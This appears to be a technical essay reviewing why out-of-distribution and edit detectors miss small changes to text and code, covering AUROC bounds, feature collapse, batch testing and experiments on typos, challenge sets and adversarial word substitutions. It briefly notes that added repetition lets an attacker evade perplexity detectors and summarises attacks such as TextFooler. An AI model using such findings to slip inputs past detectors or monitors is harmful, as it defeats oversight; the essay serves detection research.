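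Suppose a team's functions name their counter `count` 60% of the time and `total` 40% of the time, and a tool renames counters so that each name appears half the time. If nothing else differs, the total variation distance between the team's functions and the tool's output is 0.1.

TV puts a ceiling on AUROC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved this for human and machine-written text, but the proof works for any two sources:

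1. Being flagged at a given threshold is itself a property of an input, so the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV.
2. No rate can exceed 1. At a false-positive rate of x, the true-positive rate is therefore at most x + TV or 1, whichever is smaller.
3. AUROC is the area under the true-positive rate as x goes from 0 to 1. The ceiling rises until x = 1 − TV, which gives an area of (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV), and then stays at 1, which adds TV.

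The sum simplifies to:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most edits caught at a 0.5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 90.5% |

If the total variation distance is 0.1 and 1% of inputs are edited, fewer than a fifth of even the best detector's alarms would be correct at that false-positive rate.

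Even the best detector may not reach the AUROC ceiling. For the renamed counters, the ceiling is 0.595, but the best detector flags every function that contains `total` and gets an AUROC of 0.55. A detector could reach 0.595 only if 10% of edited functions contained something no clean function contains, 10% of clean functions contained something no edited function contains, and the rest were indistinguishable. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) claim that a detector which compares an input's probability under the two sources always attains the bound. Such a detector does attain the bound on the gap between the true and false positive rates at the best threshold, but the renamed counters show that it doesn't always attain the bound on AUROC.

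A working detector gives a lower bound on TV. If it catches 50% of edits at a false-positive rate of 10%, TV must be at least 0.4. A detector's failure is only weak evidence that TV is small, because a better detector might exist. Estimating TV for real text from a finite sample is also extremely hard, as *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* acknowledges. It is therefore difficult to prove that a detector does badly because of overlap between the distributions.

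### Small edits, large distances

Total variation (TV) distance compares sources rather than individual texts, so small edits can produce a large TV. Suppose a collection of stories contains no misspellings, and someone changes one character in each story to create a misspelling. Every edited story now contains a misspelling and no original story does, so TV is 1, and a spellchecker with a complete word list would reach an AUROC of 1.

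A large edit can also leave the distribution of inputs unchanged. If someone replaces each function in a collection with another drawn at random from the same collection, nearly every character changes, but the total variation distance (TV) between the original and edited distributions is 0.

Ordinary text lies in between. Suppose 60% of clean pages already contain a typo, every edited page contains one, and edited pages otherwise look just like the clean pages with typos. The best possible AUROC is then 0.70.

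Detection depends on whether the edit breaks a regularity that clean inputs follow. Renaming a variable in one place but not in the others often produces code that doesn't compile, which is easy to detect if all the reference code compiles. Renaming the variable everywhere doesn't cause this failure.

### Learning from clean inputs alone

The AUROC ceiling applies even to a detector designer who knows exactly how often each source produces each input. In practice, the designer usually has only a sample of clean inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) studies when such a sample is enough. It gives a necessary condition for learning and proves that learning is impossible in several settings, but notes that some of the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in real applications.

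*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that learning can fail even if clean and unusual inputs never overlap. In the paper's setting, the learner sees only clean examples but must get close to zero error on a mixture of clean and unusual inputs, for every pair of clean and unusual sources the assumptions allow. Any finite sample leaves gaps between the examples, and without further assumptions those gaps may contain either unseen clean inputs or unusual ones.

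| Assumption about the inputs | Can a detector learn from clean examples alone? |
|---|---|
| Clean and unusual inputs never overlap | Not always |
| A fixed minimum distance separates them | Yes |
| They never overlap, and the probability density of one source changes smoothly | Yes |
| They never overlap, and clean inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions |
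| As above, and clean inputs are spread over the region, not concentrated on points or surfaces | Yes |

"Yes" means that the learner eventually succeeds. In the second and third rows, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough if the clean inputs also lie in a region of limited size, but in the last row no fixed number is enough.

Two different strings differ by at least one character, so clean and edited texts are separated by a minimum distance as long as no edited text is identical to a clean one. The simplest learner that exploits this gap accepts the texts it has already seen and rejects all others. But to work, it must have seen nearly every text the clean source produces, which is infeasible for anything longer than a short phrase.

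Distance scores can detect an edited input only if its embedding is far enough from those of normal inputs, and a small edit often won't move it that far. The theorems showing that no method can detect every kind of unusual input describe the worst case, however. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case. A particular kind of typo may therefore still be easy to detect.

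### What the model discards

Running inputs through a model can't make two sources easier to tell apart than they already were. This is the data-processing inequality:

TV between the outputs ≤ TV between the inputs

The total variation distance (TV) between a model's outputs on original and perturbed inputs can't exceed the TV between the inputs themselves, because any rule for flagging outputs is also a rule for flagging the inputs that lead to them. TV for the inputs is the largest gap in flagging rates over all possible rules, including this one. The inequality holds for logits, hidden states, perplexity and ensemble disagreement, and random dropout doesn't change it. A bigger model may lose less of the difference between the inputs, but it can't add to it. Only information from outside the input, such as an earlier version of the file, can do that.

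How much a model loses is another matter. When a repair comes after CodeBERT's limit of 512 tokens, the model loses it completely.

Training causes less drastic losses of information. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call it feature collapse when a model maps unfamiliar inputs to the same representations as familiar ones. They note that collapse can help accuracy even though it hurts detection.

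They give an example with two measurements per input, both of which follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of the first measurement determines the label, apart from occasional noise, and the second is irrelevant. The best classifier ignores the second measurement, so it gives (1, 1000) the same answer as (1, 0), although 1,000 is far from anything in the data. Whether a detector should flag that input depends on what the second measurement represents, which the training labels don't show. If it is a medical reading, the detector presumably should flag the input, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. Spelling is a bit like the second measurement for a sentiment classifier.

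In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent (2023) proved that, in a simple artificial language task with enough data, different words that play the same role get identical features. The proof doesn't cover large pretrained models, but it suggests that the same could happen to interchangeable variable names.

Training a classifier to ignore an edit makes it more useful, but also makes the edit harder to detect. Suppose a developer adds a misspelled copy of every film review to the training set, with the original label, and training works so well that the classifier gives both versions of any review the same logits. The logits of clean and misspelled reviews then have the same distribution, so every confidence score computed from them has an AUROC of 0.5 for finding typos.

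Training a model to notice unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. In 2025, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a set of outliers. This improved detection on most of their benchmarks with new classes, but accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes fell by more than 10%. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) proves that this conflict exists for detectors based on the largest softmax probability. Training them to spread their probability evenly across classes on unusual inputs works against classifying shifted inputs correctly.

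One way to prevent collapse is to require that distances between representations roughly follow distances between inputs:

a × input distance ≤ representation distance ≤ b × input distance

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the upper limit keeps meaningless perturbations from moving the representation too far, while the lower limit keeps different inputs apart.

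These limits are harder to apply to text. Changing "not" to "nott" and changing "not" to "now" are both one-character edits, so limits based on character distance treat them alike. They would keep both edits visible without indicating which one reverses the meaning. The lower limit can also reduce performance. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023), a digit classifier did worse on coloured digits when it was forced to represent colour. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) points out that the usual proof of these limits doesn't apply to the networks people use in practice, because those networks relax one of the proof's conditions to get better results.

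Complete collapse may be rare in generative language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that models which read from left to right give different prompts different hidden states, with probability 1 if their starting weights are chosen randomly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the models' output probabilities. If every prompt has its own hidden state, the model loses no information in principle, and the TV between the hidden states equals the TV between the prompts.

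But the two hidden states may be so close together that rounding makes them identical. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so 1.003 rounds to 1. A detection score also reduces the whole hidden state to one number, and many hidden states can have the same score.

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated. It shows that if the influence of position fades with distance, their final hidden states become arbitrarily close as the sequence gets longer, and at some length rounding makes them equal.

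When asked for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, Gemini 1.5 began to answer "one" once the string reached around 300 digits. It did better when the string alternated between ones and zeros, or when the prompt warned that the answer might not be a one. The experiment shows that a model can miss a single token, but few real inputs are this repetitive, so it doesn't show that models often miss typos.

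### Smaller than ordinary variation

A simple model shows how well ordinary variation between inputs can hide an edit. Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and editing raises the average by d without changing the spread. Pick one edited and one clean input at random. The difference between their scores has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of independent scores add up. The edited input scores higher with probability:

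AUROC = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Shift in standard deviations | AUROC | Edits caught at a 0.5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.528 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 66% |

Even a shift of two standard deviations, with an "excellent" AUROC of 0.92, lets most edits through if false alarms have to be rare.

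A statistically significant difference between the scores of clean and edited inputs is weak evidence that a detector will work. With 10,000 inputs of each kind, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the mean score is about seven standard errors, so any reasonable test would find it. But using the same score to classify a single input as clean or edited is barely better than guessing.

A detector in use has no original to compare an input with, but a substitute is sometimes available. A version-control system stores the previous version of a file, and a spelling corrector can produce a likely original for a text with typos. A renamed variable may be impossible to restore this way, since no name is the correct one. Comparison texts can also be generated. DetectGPT, as described by Chakraborty and colleagues, makes many altered copies of a text and compares their probabilities with that of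 the text itself. However, it is designed to detect machine-written text, and there is no obvious reason why it should reveal a single edit.

### Many inputs at once

Averaging scores over many inputs makes a small shift easier to detect. The average score of 400 independent inputs has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √400 = 0.05, so a shift of 0.1 is two standard deviations. The AUROC for telling a batch of 400 edited inputs from a batch of 400 clean ones is about 0.92, up from 0.528 for single inputs.

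Averaging over a batch works only if the whole batch comes from one source. If 10% of the inputs in a batch are edited, the average shifts by only 0.01 and the AUROC drops to 0.56. Raising it back to 0.92 would require 40,000 inputs per batch.

The inputs must also be independent, and 400 functions from the same project probably aren't. If every pair of scores in a batch has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average more than doubles, to 0.11, and the AUROC falls to 0.74.

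Chakraborty and colleagues argue generally for testing samples in batches. For example, one post from a social media account may not be enough to tell whether a bot wrote it, but hundreds of posts might be. They prove that if two sources differ at all, the TV between batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow, and they estimate that detection requires around 1/TV² samples, where TV is measured between single samples. That estimate is about right for a slight shift in a bell curve, but far fewer samples are needed if some edits leave an unmistakable sign. If 10% of edited inputs contain something that no clean input contains, a batch of 30 edited inputs has a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

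Testing inputs in batches is useful for detecting whether a stream of traffic has changed, and researchers have also tried it on coding prompts. However, it doesn't identify which of the 400 inputs to distrust.

### Scores that answer a different question

More data won't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues argue that scores usually do, because they measure uncertainty about the label or how unusual the representation is, and neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different source.

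In one experiment, a classifier trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features it computed for the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

They also trained a simple linear classifier on features from both normal and OOD images, although a real detector wouldn't have the OOD images. Even this "oracle" made mistakes on the harder datasets, presumably because the features of normal and OOD images overlapped. But it did much better than the Mahalanobis distance, because most directions in the feature space were irrelevant and added noise. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. For the same reason,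 a detector tuned to typos may well be bad at finding renamed variables.

Such an oracle can help diagnose why small edits go undetected. If it finds the edits in a model's hidden states and the ordinary score doesn't, the problem is the score. If it fails on the hidden states but a detector that reads the raw text succeeds, the model has probably discarded the edit, or at least made it hard to find. If both fail, the sources may overlap, or the detectors may not be good enough.

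Confidence scores have similar problems. Many normal ImageNet pictures show several objects, so a classifier can reasonably assign low confidence to any one label. Confidence scores separated these pictures from OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. For text, Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained for the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on MultiNLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MultiNLI, the confidence scores also accepted more than 95% of SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, which is no better than guessing.

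Li and colleagues argue that the criticism also applies to ensembles. Disagreement between an ensemble's members reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters, which shrinks as training data accumulate, but OOD inputs still exist when the training set is large. They demonstrate this by varying only the last layer of a network. The argument is less conclusive for deep ensembles, because whole networks trained separately might still disagree about inputs far from their training data.

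Surprisingly, when likelihood is the score, a bad model of the normal inputs can detect OOD inputs better than a perfect one. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal inputs assigns low likelihood to anything far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly centres the normal inputs at minus one million assigns lower likelihood to larger inputs. Its AUROC is 0.921, because the OOD inputs happen to lie to the right of the normal ones.

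Detecting an OOD input requires comparing how likely it is under the OOD source with how likely it is under the normal source. A model of the normal source gives only the second likelihood. Perplexity has the same limitation, which helps explain why it can miss small shifts in text.

Out-of-distribution training examples may be easier to get for small edits than for new classes, because a researcher can generate typos or rename variables but can't list every object that a camera might see. However, a detector trained on those edits may recognise little else. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier with an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers, it put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters or mice.

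### Would predicting errors be enough?

An obvious reply, in line with Guérin and colleagues, is that whether the answer is wrong matters, rather than where the input came from. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* similarly offers an alternative definition of the task as finding inputs that the model can't or isn't meant to generalise to.

I think this defence works for many label-preserving edits. SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so BART may have classified many of its sentence pairs correctly. If so, its confidence was justified, and flagging those pairs would have been a nuisance. Li and colleagues more or less agree, saying that users may prefer a model that handles mild changes to one that flags them.

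The defence fails when the model is confidently wrong. A classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat has both missed an unfamiliar input and made an error. Label-changing edits can produce the same failure. Suppose a vulnerability detector gives a repaired function exactly the same output as the vulnerable version. One of the two answers is wrong, but both have the same confidence. If this happens for every pair in a test set, right and wrong answers have identical distributions of scores, and any score computed from the outputs predicts errors with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

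Detecting a model's errors is hard because it requires knowledge that the model lacks. With only two labels, a perfect error detector would also be a perfect classifier, since one could reverse every answer it flagged. The difficulty doesn't come from overlap between errors and successes. If every input has one correct answer and the model always responds to it in the same way, no input belongs to both groups, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 1 and the AUROC ceiling is no constraint.

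### Edits chosen by an attacker

Something similar holds when an attacker picks the edit. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector that withstands every edit up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands every edit up to half that size.

For text, size could be the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Suppose a detector copes with any two-character edit, meaning that it accepts and correctly labels the clean text and either rejects the edited version or labels it correctly. To classify a text that may contain a one-character edit:

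1. Run the detector. If it accepts the text, use its label.
2. If it rejects the text, try every text that is one character away until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

The search must succeed, because the clean original is one character away and the detector accepts it. Any text the search finds is at most two characters from the original, so the label is correct.

Tramèr calls this classifier inefficient because the search is intractable for images. For a 1,000-character text and an alphabet of 100 characters, there are only about 200,000 candidates one character away. Searching them is slow but feasible, but there are billions of candidates two characters away.

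The theorem also works in reverse: a classifier that withstands edits of a given size yields an inefficient detector for edits twice as large. So detection is easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in edit size. Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors of adversarial images. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One detector was reported to be 75% accurate against attacks of a certain size. By the theorem, this implies a classifier that is 75% accurate against attacks half as large, but the best real classifier reached only 30%. Most of the evaluations had used fixed attacks that were not designed to fool the detector.

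The proof makes several assumptions:

- The detector must withstand the worst edit of a given size, not just a typical one. A detector of random typos can be excellent without implying anything about robust classification.
- Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, but accepting a harmless edit doesn't. This is a form of error prediction, and it says little about the difficulty of finding every edited input.
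- The measure of size must obey the triangle inequality, so that two edits of size 1 never add up to more than 2. Character counts do, but a human rating of how much the meaning has changed may not.
- The correct label is that of the original. If one character turns "not" into "now", the edited review has a new correct answer, and a classifier that resists the edit is wrong.

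## Experiments on text classifiers

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared confidence with likelihood on 22 pairs of normal and OOD datasets. For each pair, the researchers fine-tuned the classifier RoBERTa and the text generator GPT-2, which are about the same size, on the normal data. They used RoBERTa's largest softmax probability as the confidence score and GPT-2's perplexity as the likelihood score.

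Whether perplexity or confidence detected OOD text better depended on the type of shift. Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons with a background shift. When the normal data were short film reviews and the OOD data were Yelp reviews of businesses, it had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.575 for confidence. Confidence did better in both comparisons with a semantic shift. For example, when the OOD data were news stories on new topics, its AUROC was 0.789, against 0.602 for perplexity.

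Classifiers tend to discard features that don't help predict the label, so their confidence may not change when background features do. Perplexity, however, depends on every token, including those irrelevant to the label.

### Edited sentence pairs

Eight of the 22 OOD sets are "challenge sets", which researchers build to expose a model's weaknesses. One consists of film reviews that people rewrote. The other seven are for natural-language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). Their normal data come from MultiNLI, a dataset for the same task.

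| How the OOD set was made | Perplexity | Confidence | Detector trained on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rewrote film reviews as little as possible to reverse the sentiment | 0.535 | 0.637 | 0.775 |
| One misspelled word in the premise | 0.439 | 0.577 | 0.984 |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 0.445 | 0.605 | 0.999 |
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 0.424 | 0.617 | 0.998 |
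| "and true is true" added to the premise five times | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| An antonym makes the hypothesis contradict the premise | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |
| Pairs that require reasoning about numbers | 0.275 | 0.758 | 0.997 |
| New pairs generated from templates (HANS) | 0.983 | 0.550 | 1.000 |

The detector in the last column is a simple classifier that counts words. The researchers trained it on 80% of the normal and OOD examples and tested it on the rest, so it had an advantage that a real detector wouldn't have.

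Confidence has an AUROC of 0.637 on the film reviews rewritten to change the correct answer, and 0.617 when the edit adds a truism that leaves the answer unchanged. An operator who sees a drop in confidence therefore learns little about whether the label should change.

The paper describes three ways the scores fail. In the first, the classifier relies on a spurious feature, a clue that works on the training data but not in general. In HANS, the two sentences share most of their words, but the second doesn't follow from the first, as with "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". A classifier that has learned to treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows will be confidently wrong. Perplexity detects these examples very well, presumably because the template sentences read so differently from MultiNLI.

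The second is that the shift is too small. Adding a short phrase to the end of the hypothesis leaves most of the text unchanged, and perplexity does slightly worse than guessing at detecting the change.

The third is repetition. Language models assign high probability to repeated phrases, so an edit that adds repetition can make a text stranger while lowering its perplexity. For example, if a sentence pair has 30 tokens and a perplexity of 20, repeating "and true is true" five times adds about 20 tokens. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, the perplexity drops to 8. The antonym pairs have the same problem because the hypothesis is nearly a copy of the premise. The paper notes that an attacker could use repetition to get past a perplexity detector.

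The AUROC of 0.045 shows that perplexity responded strongly to the antonym pairs, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give 0.955, but the operator would have to know in advance that the edited inputs are more predictable than normal ones. A detector could instead flag both unusually high and unusually low perplexity, though it would then raise false alarms on plain, predictable text.

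The results for misspellings are odd. A misspelled word should make a premise less predictable, so perplexity should score a little above 0.5, but it scores 0.439. The trained detector scores 0.984, even though it only counts words and can't recognise a misspelling it has never seen. Perhaps the same misspellings recur, or the two sets differ in something else, such as formatting. I wouldn't take the 0.984 as evidence that word counts can find typos in general.

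The trained detector succeeds on the appended phrases because the same few words appear in every edited example. The two standard scores miss this information even though it is in the input. The rewritten film reviews are harder because people reverse a review's sentiment with ordinary words, and with different ones each time. A better detector could still exceed 0.775, since the trained one ignores word order and reached only 0.720 on the new news topics, where confidence scored higher without seeing any OOD examples.

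### BLOOD and the type of shift

BLOOD was designed to use the classifier's internal layers rather than its outputs, and measures how sharply those layers react to small changes in a hidden state. In 2023, Jelenić and colleagues tested it on one semantic shift and one background shift. For the semantic shift, they trained classifiers on half of the topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other half as OOD data. For the background shift, they used film reviews and Yelp reviews, much like the 2021 experiments. They ran both tests on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, another pretrained model of similar size.

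| Score | RoBERTa, new topics | RoBERTa, Yelp | ELECTRA, new topics | ELECTRA, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOD, last step | 0.616 | 0.627 | 0.625 | 0.594 |
| Largest probability | 0.695 | 0.543 | 0.632 | 0.430 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.689 | 0.491 | 0.657 | 0.413 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.720 | 0.594 | 0.642 | 0.393 |

BLOOD detects the Yelp reviews better than the other scores in this table, but it reaches at most 0.627. In 2021, GPT-2's perplexity reached 0.987 on nearly the same pair of sources. A separate language model seems much more useful than any of these scores for detecting a change of style or subject.

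The ensemble and the largest probability do worse than guessing on ELECTRA because the classifiers perform better on Yelp reviews than on the film reviews they were trained on. ELECTRA's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found, was about 0.95 on Yelp and 0.89 on the film reviews. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews, which are longer, contain more clues to the sentiment. Higher confidence on Yelp is correct for predicting errors and is a failure only if the goal is to detect a change of source.

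BLOOD scores also rise with the degree of shift. They are lowest on the training data, slightly higher on unseen normal data, higher again on closely related OOD data, and highest on unrelated text. But this compares whole datasets, and a score could rank them correctly yet be insensitive to a typo.

Detection performance also depends heavily on the classifier's training task. When RoBERTa was trained to sort patents into nine categories, BLOOD distinguished patents from unrelated text with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.702 for the largest class probability. With only two of the categories, the AUROC fell to 0.797 for BLOOD and rose to 0.897 for the largest class probability.

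Jelenić and colleagues think that training on a difficult task also makes the network's transformations sharper around unfamiliar inputs, which helps BLOOD. An easy task requires smaller changes to the model. It also leaves fewer normal inputs that are hard to classify, so low confidence becomes a better sign of unfamiliar text. A ranking of detectors from one classification task may therefore not hold for another, even with the same base model and similar text.

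### Raising the typo rate

None of those tests varied the number of edits while keeping everything else the same. Suresh and colleagues did this in 2026 with their small GPT-2 trained on typo-free stories. They chose a percentage of words and put one typo in each, by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a nearby one on the keyboard, or changing capitalisation. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how the tokenizer splits a word. This makes the experiment cleaner but removes one way typos affect ordinary language models.

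The simplest measure from the sparse autoencoder is the number of different features that become active as the model reads a story. This number rose almost linearly with the typo rate. At layer 6 of 8, a story with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features than the clean version.

Their combined autoencoder score can be compared with two older scores:

| Score | AUROC, 20% of words misspelled | AUROC, 80% of words misspelled |
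|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

When 20% of words are misspelled, the autoencoder scores of clean and misspelled stories still overlap considerably. At 80% they hardly overlap, and a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average accepts 97.7% of clean stories and flags 99.8% of misspelled ones. The score therefore starts to separate clean from misspelled stories at or below 20%, but doesn't separate them well until somewhere between 20% and 80%. Even 20% is a high rate, since it means 40 misspelled words in a 200-word story.

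The overlap at 20% probably occurs because averaging the score over all the characters in a story dilutes the effect of the typos. It doesn't come from the data, since a spellchecker could catch a single typo in these stories.

At the 20% rate, the three scores were almost uncorrelated (no pairwise correlation exceeded 0.09 in absolute value). The autoencoder score and the Mahalanobis distance therefore flagged different misspelled stories, so a detector that combined them might catch more than either one alone. At the 80% rate, the correlation between these two scores was 0.66, presumably because heavily misspelled stories are unusual by any reasonable measure.

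An operator also can't tell from a high score whether the text contains misspellings or is written in a different style. The average score was 528 on clean stories, 569 on stories with half the words misspelled, 558 on modern poetry and 600 on Shakespeare.

Typos were harder to detect with Llama 3.1 8B. Misspelling 80% of the words raised the average score from 772 to 859, but the clean and misspelled texts overlapped more than with GPT-2. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's much larger and more varied training data, which probably included many typos.

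### Unfamiliar text and unreliable answers

Typos also affect how well a model's hidden states predict whether a statement is true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden state of the last token. They then altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation, and used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each altered dataset was to the model.

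They checked this measure with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data are public. Statements with high perplexity did tend to contain word sequences that were rare in the data.

Before any edits, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B distinguished true from false simple factual statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as typos, punctuation noise and changes in word order raised the perplexity. It fell at a similar rate on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so a correct answer to the original question did not indicate that the probe would remain accurate after the edits.

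Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on each altered version of the data, so the decline can't be due to the probes having seen only clean text. An operator might train a probe only once, on clean statements, and that probe could well do worse.

Translation into French or Spanish hardly raised perplexity, but it hurt the probes more than such a small rise would suggest. French is familiar to a model trained on a lot of it, but the model's hidden states may still separate true from false less well in French than in English. An operator who used perplexity to decide when to trust the probe would have had no warning.

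The link between perplexity and probe performance is also between dataset averages, so it doesn't show that perplexity can identify individual statements with typos.

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, compared how uncertainty measures respond to different kinds of noise. They gave language models multiple-choice questions about the meanings of words, each preceded by a few solved examples. In one experiment they rephrased the question and added special characters in increasing amounts. In another they left the question unchanged and gave wrong answers to more and more of the examples.

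They measured the response with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if uncertainty always rises with the amount of noise and 0 if there is no upward or downward trend. These are the results for the entropy of the model's answer:

| Model | Noisier question | More wrong examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.213 | 0.177 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.115 | 0.385 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.081 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.295 | 0.737 |
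| Mistral-7B | −0.039 | 0.546 |

Noise in the question had little effect on entropy for any of the five models. Wrong examples had a much larger effect for all but the smallest Llama model. This makes sense because contradictory examples make it unclear which answer the user wants, while a question with a few stray symbols may still have an obvious answer.

Semantic entropy and UQ_ICL responded somewhat more than entropy to noisy questions on the three Llama models and less on Qwen, but their correlations were also weak. Semantic entropy groups several generated answers by meaning and measures how much the groups vary. Its correlations ranged from 0.089 to 0.288 across the four models. UQ_ICL tries to separate uncertainty due to the data from uncertainty due to the model, and its correlations ranged from 0.084 to 0.310.

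Chung and colleagues wanted a low correlation for their own measure because it is meant to capture only the ambiguity in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), and they treat a noisy question as a test of the model's limitations (epistemic uncertainty). On the same four models, its correlations ranged from 0.026 to 0.289. These low values fit that aim, but they also mean that the measure would detect edited questions poorly.

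Entropy was much better at predicting errors. On the same kind of questions, it distinguished Llama 2 7B's wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.872, even though its correlation with the amount of noise was only 0.213.

### Words chosen to change the prediction

Unlike the edits discussed so far, those in a word-level adversarial attack are chosen to fool the model. A program replaces words with similar ones until the classifier changes its answer, while trying to preserve the meaning and grammar. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark from four such attacks on four models and four datasets of reviews and news.

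The four attacks are TextFooler, TF-adjusted, PWWS and BAE, which uses the language model BERT to suggest replacements. TextFooler requires the sentence embeddings of the original and edited texts to have a cosine similarity above 0.5. TF-adjusted is a version of TextFooler that requires a higher similarity, so that people are less likely to notice the change. Some attacks query the classifier hundreds of times per text. Generating 5,000 examples from long film reviews took up to 44 hours, so Yoo and colleagues released their examples.

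Their own detector, robust density estimation, is a version of the Mahalanobis approach with two extra steps:

1. Take the embeddings of the training texts from the classifier's second-to-last layer.
2. Reduce them to fewer dimensions with kernel principal component analysis, which looks for the main patterns of variation, including curved ones.
3. Find the subset of training texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This is the most tightly packed group of a given size, and it leaves out the outliers.
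4. Fit a Gaussian for each class to the texts that remain.
5. Flag a new text if its embedding has a low probability.

The second step is necessary because the original embeddings barely vary in some directions. Yoo and colleagues found variances of around 10⁻¹² in BERT and RoBERTa. In a direction with that variance, a deviation of 0.001 adds about a million to the squared Mahalanobis distance, so a meaningless fluctuation can outweigh the deviations in all other directions.

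The third step matters because a single outlier can distort a Gaussian. Suppose four training texts have embeddings at −1, 0, 1 and 20 on a line. Their mean is 5 and their variance is about 101, so a new text at 10 has a squared distance of only 0.25 and looks typical. The three most tightly packed embeddings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a Gaussian fitted to them puts the new text at a squared distance of 100.

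Yoo and colleagues tested the detector on BERT and RoBERTa. They compared it with GPT-2's perplexity, a Gaussian without the two extra steps, and a method that looks for rare words. The detector had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. It needs no adversarial examples for training or tuning, whereas the rare-word method needs some for tuning.

The advantage over the other detectors therefore held for almost every attack. The attacks differed in how often they worked. TF-adjusted produced only about 80 successful examples from 1,700 short film reviews in SST-2, too few to include, so there are 30 combinations instead of 32.

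Yoo and colleagues calculate their other metrics with the threshold set so that the detector flags 10% of clean texts. That would be far too many false alarms wherever adversarial texts are rare.

### Why successful attacks can be easier to find

When the number of changed words is fixed, carefully chosen words can be easier to detect than random ones, because the benchmark keeps only edits that changed the prediction.

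Suppose a classifier's two classes have embeddings centred at −4 and 4 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier switches its answer at 0. Replacing two words at random in a text at −4 might move it to −3.5, which is closer to its class's centre than most clean texts are. An attack that replaces two words succeeds only if it moves the text past 0. If it stops as soon as the answer changes, the text might end up at 0.2, which is 3.8 standard deviations from the nearest centre. Fewer than one clean text in 5,000 lies that far from its class's centre.

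A classifier often has low confidence in this region too, so both confidence and distance scores can detect the attack. Neither score would change much after the random replacement. A high AUROC on successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find small edits in general.

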